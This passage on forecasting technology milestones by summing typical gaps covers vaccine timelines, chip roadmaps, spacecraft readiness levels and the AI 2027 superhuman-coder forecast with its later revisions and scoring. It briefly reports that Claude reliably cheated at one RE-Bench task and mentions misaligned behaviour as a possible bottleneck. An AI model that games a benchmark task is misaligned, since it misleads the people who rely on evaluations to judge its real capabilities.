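Dated forecasts for a COVID-19 vaccine were mixed, but none predicted as long a wait as the sum of the usual gaps. Anthony Fauci, the leading infectious disease expert on the White House coronavirus task force, estimated that a vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months. In March 2020 President Trump also gave 12 to 18 months, which meant March to September 2021. The emergency authorisation came three months before that window opened. CTV News reported that Trump later claimed the United States could have a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The authorisation came five weeks after the election.

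Researchers' forecasts depended on who was surveyed and what they were asked. In May 2020, most of the more than 1,000 virus specialists in one survey thought, correctly, that a vaccine was likely within 18 months. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, which reports the survey, calls this forecast very optimistic because a new vaccine usually takes ten years.

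For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June 2020. They asked experts instead of relying on history because the research effort was unprecedented. The experts gave their best, soonest and latest estimates for three milestones. The averages below come from Kish (2020), *McGill-CMU Study*. The last column shows what happened in the United States.

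| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 |

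All three milestones arrived before the average "soonest" date. Kane and colleagues didn't define "soonest" as a particular percentile, so the misses don't give a calibration rate. They are also much weaker evidence than three independent misses would be, because an early trial result made the other two milestones likely to be early.

The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, and a 30% chance that the first widely used vaccine would carry the FDA's most serious safety warning. Neither happened, but a well-calibrated expert could easily have given those chances.

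### Why the gaps shrank

Overlapping phases saved a lot of time. With the experts' most likely figures, phases 1, 2 and 3 take 18 months one after another, 14 months if phases 1 and 2 start together, and nine months if all three start together. Some companies ran phases 1 and 2 together, and some ran all three at once. Companies usually run the phases in sequence so that they can cancel a later, more expensive trial if an earlier one fails. The typical gap therefore includes time that developers spend waiting for results that justify continuing.

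Governments made it easier to take that risk. In April 2020, the US government promised Moderna up to $483 million to speed up its late-stage trials and manufacturing. McDonnell and colleagues' experts said money could pay for experienced investigators and more trial sites, and for manufacturing large amounts before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. They didn't think money alone would make a vaccine more likely to succeed.

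Earlier research had shortened the preclinical work. Scientists had studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS and understood the spike protein that many of the new vaccines targeted. Researchers had also been developing mRNA technology for years. Many of the experts still expected established kinds of vaccine to have a better chance, but an mRNA vaccine came first.

The spread of the disease made phase 3 faster, because a trial has to wait until enough participants fall ill. Suppose 20,000 people receive a placebo and researchers need 150 cases, nearly all of which will be in that group. The trial needs seven and a half months if one person in 1,000 falls ill each month, but only six weeks if five in 1,000 do. The historical average length of phase 3 reflects infection rates that may be very different from those in a pandemic.

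By April 2020, a forecaster could have known about the money, the earlier research and the plans to overlap phases, but not how many people would be infected around the trial sites that autumn. She would have done best to remove the parts of each past gap that no longer applied. The two simulations did much of this and were far more accurate than the sum of the unadjusted averages.

### The AIDS vaccine

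In April 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first US trial in people began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped. People often retell her statement as a promise of a finished vaccine. No regulator has licensed an HIV vaccine in the 42 years since her announcement, so anyone who took it to mean that a usable vaccine would soon follow was wrong by decades.

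A forecast based on typical gaps would probably have been wrong too. Adding 10.7 years to April 1984 gives the end of 1994. In Pronker and colleagues' data, which didn't exist in 1984, HIV vaccines took 17 years to get through phase 3, but even that figure would only have moved the date to 2001. Either forecast needed a separate probability that the later steps would fail.

Having many candidates didn't produce an HIV vaccine. MacPherson and colleagues counted 60 efforts to develop one since 2005, none of which led to a licence. Across all the diseases they studied, the chance of getting from phase 1 to a licence within 12 years was at most about 7%. If each HIV vaccine had an independent 7% chance, the chance of all 60 failing would be only about 1%, though the true figure is higher because some of the efforts were recent. The candidates faced the same obstacles, since HIV mutates quickly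 and people almost never clear the infection naturally. By contrast, McDonnell and colleagues' experts noted in 2020 that the coronavirus mutated relatively slowly and that infected people seemed to develop a protective immune response.

The two vaccines are famous because their timing was unusual, so they can't show how often either method fails, but they do show that both methods can give dates that are too early or too late. The typical gaps were far too long for COVID-19 and far too short for HIV. Officials expected a COVID-19 vaccine slightly later than it arrived, and encouraged people to expect an HIV vaccine much too soon.

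### Computer chips

Every few years, chip makers introduce a new generation of manufacturing process that makes smaller components than the last. They traditionally named each generation after a length in nanometres. In 1994, the US Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap with three years between generations. The table compares the roadmap's dates with the years when Intel, then the leading manufacturer, first sold processors from each generation.

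| Generation | Roadmap date | Intel's first processors | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |
| 100 nanometres (sold as 90) | 2007 | 2004 | 3 |
| 70 nanometres (sold as 65) | 2010 | 2006 | 4 |

The error grew from one year to four because the roadmap's gap was too long almost every time, which is clearly a shared error. The four gaps in the table took nine years in total instead of 12.

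A forecaster who switched to the observed pace would have done well for a while. From 1997 to 2014, Intel introduced eight more generations at gaps of 2, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 years, an average of 2.1. Using those eight gaps and Student's t distribution, which allows for the small sample, she would have given an 80% range of about 1.2 to 3.1 years for the next gap. Intel planned the next generation, 10-nanometre, for 2016 but didn't ship it in large volumes until 2019, five years after the previous one.

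Seventeen years of regular gaps gave little warning of Intel's delay. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of a comparable generation, which it called "7-nanometre", in 2018, so part of the delay was specific to Intel. The industry as a whole still took about four years to reach that generation. Because companies can give comparable generations different names, a forecaster should define a chip milestone by what the process can make.

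The roadmap was partly a plan. A chip maker can't start a new generation until its suppliers have the right machines and materials ready, and the suppliers used the roadmap to decide when that should be. This coordination could make the dates come true, but it could also make them too late, because a company that expected its rivals to keep to the roadmap had a reason to reach the next generation before them. The roadmap's record therefore can't show how well typical gaps predict progress in a field where nobody coordinates the work.

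### Spacecraft and readiness levels

NASA and the US Department of Defense rate a technology's readiness from 1 (scientists have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the technology has worked in a real mission). A forecaster could treat these levels as milestones, record how long past technologies took to move from each level to the next, and add up the typical gaps that remain for a new technology.

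Much of the research on readiness and schedules doesn't measure the time between readiness levels. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007), for example, relates how far spacecraft projects fell behind schedule to the average readiness of their technology. GAO had identified immature technology as a main cause of delays in military space projects. But slippage depends on the planned schedule as well as on how long the work takes, so a project with an immature instrument can still finish on time if its managers allowed ten years.

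A forecaster can still use past slippage to correct a plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that projects starting at level 4 usually take 1.8 times as long as planned, and those starting at level 7 usually take 1.2 times as long. The forecast for a five-year plan would then be nine years from level 4 or six years from level 7. This is similar to adjusting an expert's estimates using the expert's past errors, as described earlier. It requires good records of how delay varies with readiness, a relationship specialists have debated. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011) re-examined several of Dubos and colleagues' claims about schedule risk and how to model it.

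A spacecraft's average readiness can also hide the instrument that will delay its launch. Dubos and Saleh treated a spacecraft as a portfolio of technologies and studied how the number of instruments and the differences in their readiness affected the delivery date. If nine instruments are ready and the tenth needs four more years, the launch has to wait four years, which is an extreme case of merge bias.

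Measured times between levels would also have problems. The levels are ranks, so the step from 5 to 6 may need far more work than the step from 3 to 4. The timing of the last steps can also depend on when a rocket and a suitable mission are available. If engineers move a proven instrument to a harsher environment, such as the surface of Venus, its readiness level falls and they have to repeat some of the steps. A forecaster would need a separate estimate of the gaps for each kind of technology, with wide ranges.

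Space projects could also provide a direct test of calibration. Since 2009, NASA has generally required large projects to have enough money and time for a 70% chance of meeting both their budget and their schedule. Project teams often estimate that chance with a simulation like the ones described earlier. If the estimates are calibrated, about 14 of 20 independent projects should meet both targets, and there is a 5% chance that ten or fewer will. The test would have to use the budget and schedule each project originally committed to, and allow for shared causes of delay, such as a budget cut.

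### Looking for a direct comparison

Preliminary searches found no published study that scored both kinds of forecast on the same technological milestones, although a more thorough search might. The COVID-19 forecasts are close to such a comparison, but they can't show which method is better. Shnaydman and Scannell forecast an approval, while Kane and colleagues asked when people could get a vaccine. Forecasters in October also had six months more information than those in April.

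Kane and colleagues' survey allows a small comparison between a gap implied by experts' dates and the real one. The experts' average best guesses put about six and a half months between the first large trial's results and a vaccine for the general public. The real gap was just over five months, from Pfizer's announcement on 9 November 2020 to 19 April 2021, when every US state had opened vaccination to all adults. The implied gap was about right, but the date for the general public was more than five months too late, mainly because the experts expected the trial results in March 2021.

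Adding the implied gap to 9 November gives a forecast of late May 2021 for a vaccine for the general public, about five weeks too late. That is much better than the original forecast, but the comparison is unfair because the revised forecast uses the date of the trial results, which the experts didn't have in June.

Clinical trial registries could support a fairer test. When researchers register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government database, they give an expected completion date, and the database keeps earlier versions of each record. Someone could compare each trial's original expected date with a date calculated from the typical length of similar trials, using only data available at registration. Both forecasts would then start from the same point and be checked against the same actual completion date, across thousands of trials.

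This would test single gaps rather than whole chains. It would show only which date was closer, because researchers don't register probabilities. Their dates may also be targets they hope to meet. Abandoned trials would need the same treatment as other unfinished gaps.

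## An AI timeline built from gaps: the AI 2027 forecast of superhuman coders

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the programming at a leading AI company early in 2027 and are far more capable than people by the end of the year. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made the gap-based forecast that accompanied it, *Timelines Forecast*. They started from a test that they expected AI systems to pass soon, listed the further abilities AI would need, estimated how long each would take, and added up the estimates. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates using the same list.

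### The target and the starting milestone

AI 2027 forecasts when the first "superhuman coder" will exist inside a leading AI company. For a system to qualify, the company must be able to run 30 copies of it for every research engineer on staff, using 5% of the company's computing power. A company with 100 research engineers would need to run 3,000 copies. Each copy must finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

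The starting milestone is a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks such as making a training program run faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, created the benchmark. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code provided, and a score of 1 matches a solution written by a human expert. The median score for people was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI system in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best one.

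Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of RE-Bench's seven tasks, one because an AI system could succeed by luck and the other because Claude reliably cheated at it. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts and roughly what they thought the best person would average. An S-shaped curve fitted to past top scores reached that level in 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range of September 2025 to January 2031 for the saturation date, and Jurkovic gave one of 1 August 2025 to 1 November 2026.

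### The seven gaps

Each milestone adds a requirement to those of the one before, so AI can't reach them out of order. The table gives each forecaster's median in months, with the 80% range in brackets. These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, which can differ from calendar months.

| Gap | What AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long software projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
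| Engineering complexity | Work in files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
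| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many copies as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Everything else | Overcome any obstacle not listed above | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first gap uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland thought that a system that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% success rate on tasks of 0.5 to 15 hours, and that the first milestone required the same rate on tasks of 8 to 1,000 hours. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 2.7 and 89 hours, which are five doublings apart. At his typical doubling time of three months, five doublings take 15 months. His simulation, which also allowed the doubling time to change,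 gave a median of 18 months.

The forecasters had little data for most of the other gaps. Lifland treated the extra difficulty of large codebases as two doublings in size, which would take six months at three months each. He halved that because nothing else about the task would get harder. FutureSearch estimated 11 months for the same gap, partly because AI might need to understand a million lines of code and companies might have to create training data for it. For work without tests, Lifland guessed ranges for three quantities, asked the AI model o3-mini to combine them, and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it felt roughly right.

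The forecast is built from gaps, but most of its numbers are expert judgements like those in the studies of software projects. None of the seven estimates is an average of completed gaps from earlier technologies.

The overlap between steps is also hard to judge. Developers work on cost, speed and large codebases at the same time, so when AI reaches one milestone, much of the progress needed for the next may already have been made. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to count only the remaining progress. Jurkovic, for example, thought that working without feedback amounted to 12 to 24 months of progress, but that AI able to do very long projects would already have made about half of it. He settled on a median of three months because he thought skills learned on tasks with clear feedback might carry over to tasks without it.

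### From months of progress to a date

Lifland's median gaps add up to 42.5 months, but the median total is longer because the estimates have long tails. If each gap is lognormal, his ranges and the correlation of 0.7 used in the simulation give a median total of about 53 months. The average total is about 140 months because a few simulated chains take decades.

AI systems would also speed up the research along the way, which would shorten the wait. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. Computing power would keep growing at the same pace, so AI progress as a whole would be (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast.

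The simulation gradually sped up algorithmic progress as AI crossed the gaps, but a coding error made the whole speed grow exponentially, when only the part above the 2024 pace should have. For example, if progress started at 1.1 times the 2024 pace, only the extra 0.1 should have grown exponentially.

| Share of the gaps crossed | Intended speed of algorithmic progress | Speed in the faulty program |
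|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The faulty rule is right at the start and end but overstates how much AI helps in between. With these figures, 53 months of progress would take about 34 calendar months under the intended rule and 28 under the faulty one. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the model's median by about nine months.

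A hand calculation comes within a month of Lifland's published median of December 2028, which came from a simulation. Measured from April 2025, his lognormal range for RE-Bench has a median of October 2026, and adding 28 months gives February 2029. The forecast is for systems inside the company, which Lifland and Jurkovic expected to be about a month ahead of public ones, so subtracting a month gives January 2029. The agreement is partly luck, because the hand calculation leaves out several things, including a slowdown from 2029 as companies run short of money for more computing power.

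The table gives each forecaster's median date for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges. It also includes a second method, which extrapolates the time horizon without using the list of gaps.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | not given | not given |
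| Time horizon, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | not given |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | not given | not given |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's overall median was later than either of his models' because he allowed for outside events and for mistakes in the models.

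His revision in May 2025, a month after publication, moved the gap model's median by 15 months. About eight of those months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress. About four more came from new assumptions about how fast the research workforce would grow. He changed the model in response to feedback, not because AI progress had slowed. An error in a model's structure can evidently affect the forecast as much as an error in any one gap.

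The most likely year hardly changed. It was 2027 in the April forecast, and 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely in the May forecast. The distribution has such a long tail that its peak comes years before its median.

### Objections and replies

In mid-2025, a computational physicist examined the code, concentrating on what happens when progress accelerates. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. Changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds left the most likely date for a superhuman coder at 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

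Lifland replied that someone who assumes a much shorter starting time horizon should also think it less likely that progress is already accelerating. In his May revision, he made acceleration more likely as the time horizon grew. He also gave the 10% figure a range of uncertainty, which answered another of the physicist's complaints, that such an influential number had none.

The objection is much more serious for the time-horizon method than for the gap model. In the gap model, only the first gap uses the accelerating curve, and that gap covers about five doublings. Five doublings take 15 months at a steady three months each, and about 12 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland's two changes to the curve each moved the gap model's median by about a month, in opposite directions.

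The physicist also thought there was little evidence for the curve. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments for it was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after finishing them, but they now call this argument mistaken. If older models waited longer for release, the true gaps between models were longer than their release dates suggest, so recent progress was slower than it looked. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic also added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They thereby conceded a good part of the criticism, though they still think a forecast based on judgement is better than none.

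Even if AI crosses every gap on the list, it may still be unable to replace programmers, because new obstacles appear once the old ones are gone. Looking back after six months, FutureSearch (2025) quoted an interview in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named the bottleneck as "Actually making it work," which is hard to estimate in months. By 2026, one of the project's forecasters was suggesting that poor judgement and misaligned behaviour, neither of which was on the 2025 list, might hold AI coders back more than a lack of technical skill.

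The last row, "everything else", was meant to cover such surprises. Lifland gave it 5.5 months, or 13% of his total, and FutureSearch gave it 14.7 months, or 20%. Whether that is enough depends on how often similar lists have turned out to be incomplete, and neither forecaster had a record of that. Lifland said that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected, which is a reason to make the allowance larger.

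The listed gaps could be wrong too. In December 2025, Lifland found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. His original median was 6.9 months (about 0.6 years). Correcting the mistake would have given 0.7 years using the trend in RE-Bench results, or 1.9 years using price trends measured by the research group Epoch AI.

### Extrapolating the time horizon instead

The rival method has fewer parts. Lifland and Jurkovic started with the time horizon of the best public model, 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then had to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would need.

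Jurkovic chose about 250 hours of work, or a month and a half, while Lifland chose 20,000 hours, or ten working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI system capable of six-month projects in a real company would probably be enough. But METR's tasks were tidier than real work, and the people who set the human times were often less expert, so he required a much longer horizon on METR's scale.

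| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at 4.5 months each | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

An 80-fold disagreement about the requirement shifts the forecast by 28 months if progress is steady, but by only eight months if it accelerates. These figures leave out the speedup from AI research and the extra time needed to make the system cheap and fast.

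Lifland gave the gap model significantly more weight because it accounts for messy code and poor feedback explicitly, whereas the simpler method includes them only in the required time horizon. However, both methods depend on METR's trend. The time-horizon gap is the largest in the gap model, at 42% of the total, and Lifland also used the doubling time to estimate the gap for large codebases. If the trend is misleading, both forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

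Time horizons have grown quickly since then. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a median forecast that the best time horizon at a 50% success rate would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. Early that year, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, one doubling short of the median. According to the post, estimates for the latest models are noisy because there are few very long tasks and people often guessed how long those would take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. The time horizons Lifland and Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need, at the stricter 80% success rate, are well beyond what those tasks can measure.

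### Has AI saturated RE-Bench?

Forecasters can check only the starting milestone in the chain with an existing benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic point out that benchmarks for the later ones don't exist yet. A forecaster who wanted to revise the chain after each step would therefore have trouble knowing when a step had happened.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported an average RE-Bench score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Another rise of the same size would reach 1.5. A preliminary search found no higher published score, so it is unclear whether any model has since passed 1.5.

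The published record may also understate what the best models could do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* calculates pass rates from METR's records: 97% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35% for Gemini 3 Pro. The pass mark is roughly the average human score, far below 1.5, so the 97% doesn't show that the benchmark was saturated. But if Opus 4.6 was that far ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the same tasks, its average score could have been well above Google's figures.

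As of 7 October 2026, Jurkovic's range has 25 days left. If a model has reached a score of 1.5 since the end of February, or does so by 1 November, both ranges will contain the date. Otherwise, the date will be later than Jurkovic's range but could still fall within Lifland's, which runs until January 2031. A score counts only if it covers the right five tasks and the AI costs no more than a person doing the same task.

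The two forecasts can be scored provisionally as of the end of February 2026. If both ranges are lognormal and measured from April 2025, Jurkovic gave about a 65% chance that AI would have saturated RE-Bench by then, and Lifland gave about 30%. If it hadn't, their Brier scores are 0.65² = 0.42 and 0.30² = 0.09, where lower is better. A single event is little evidence of either forecaster's skill, and an unpublished score above 1.5 by that date would reverse the ranking.

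Other forecasts were less aggressive than Jurkovic's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people whose median forecast for the top RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.1. The actual result was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the tasks. Google later reported 1.04 for the same model, so scores depend on the details of the test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two members of the group, did worst on the RE-Bench question because they expected faster progress. In Metaculus' *When will a score of 1.5 be first reached in RE-Bench* (2025), 13 forecasters gave a median of 31 March 2027, with half the probability between September 2026 and October 2027.

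The forecast of a superhuman coder is much harder to score. The lower ends of Lifland's ranges have passed, and the group's 2026 updates still put full automation of coding in the future. That is no evidence against him, because he gave only a 10% chance of arrival before those lower ends, which were December 2025 in his April forecast and February 2026 in his May forecast. The upper ends of his ranges are after 2050 and in 2095. Jurkovic's time-horizon forecast has the earliest upper end, in 2033, so it will be the first that could miss because of a late arrival.

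### How fast events have moved compared with the scenario

The scenario also dates earlier events, which can be checked before its final date arrives. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the predicted change in each quantity with the actual change. It put the overall pace of progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Individual results varied widely:

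- AI was supposed to solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, up from 72%, so AI made less than a fifth of the predicted improvement.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- A leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value by October.
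- The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real lead among the top American companies was closer to zero to two months.

The 65% depends on how the results are combined. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the group considers less informative than what AI can do with it. The group therefore averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. That choice is defensible, though the group was grading its own predictions and chose this method after seeing the results.

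The time horizon grew either about on schedule or about a third too slowly, depending on the comparison. It grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on a graph the group had originally shared, but that graph contained an error. Forecasters who want to be scored fairly need to save the exact numbers behind a graph as well as the graph.

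One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders said in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the effect at the start of 2025. The measured pace can therefore be low even when the effect is growing about as fast as predicted.

Later in 2026, the group repeated the exercise and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. It had dropped predictions that were already settled, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two figures cover different questions and the rise doesn't purely reflect faster progress. The group thought the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 had been accurate. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate, because it had China merging its AI projects into a single national effort by then, and there was no sign of this.

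The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 21 months before Lifland's April 2025 median of December 2028, so a pace below 1 doesn't mean that the gap model's median was too early. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, full automation of coding would come in late 2027, or in mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff. Both dates are before Lifland's median, which would look slightly too late if the pace since April 2025 were the only evidence.

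### Replacing the gap model

The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025 that no longer adds up a list of gaps. The model's first milestone is an "Automated Coder", which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model's original version estimated how capable such a system would have to be by extrapolating METR's time horizon. This brought back the problem the gaps were meant to solve, because nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

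In 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate the required capability. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version, the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from the summer of 2026, the uplift would reach 20 in the spring of 2028.

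The current uplift is uncertain. In an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, employees gave an average estimate of 4, but they may overestimate the benefit. Kokotajlo used a METR study to set a lower limit of 1.04. Starting from an uplift of 1.5 instead of 2 would add five months to his forecast.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced those choices. As with the two 2025 methods, the agreement between these three is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters.

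The forecasters' median dates for artificial general intelligence moved later during 2025 and then earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The group uses the term to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
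| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the argument from benchmarks and gaps convinced him. Listing the gaps led him to a later date, as unpacking a task often does. Lifland instead moved his median earlier, to 2032, in December 2024, because of early versions of the timelines model and higher RE-Bench scores than he had expected.

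Several newspapers confused two statistics when they reported the later dates as a retreat from a prediction that AI would arrive in 2027. That was the most likely single year in the forecasts, whereas the new dates were medians. The medians had still moved later in nine months, by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. The group's next update gave slightly earlier dates again.

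Lifland now thinks his overall median forecast from April 2025, which put a superhuman coder in 2030, looks better than the gap model's forecast of December 2028 from the same month. He is glad that he allowed for mistakes in the model. He still adds time for possible mistakes, but less than before, because the new model has had more testing.

The 2025 forecast assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow AI development, and the group now says explicitly that its dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company does slow it, a late arrival can't fairly be scored as a miss unless someone can estimate how much of the delay the slowdown caused.
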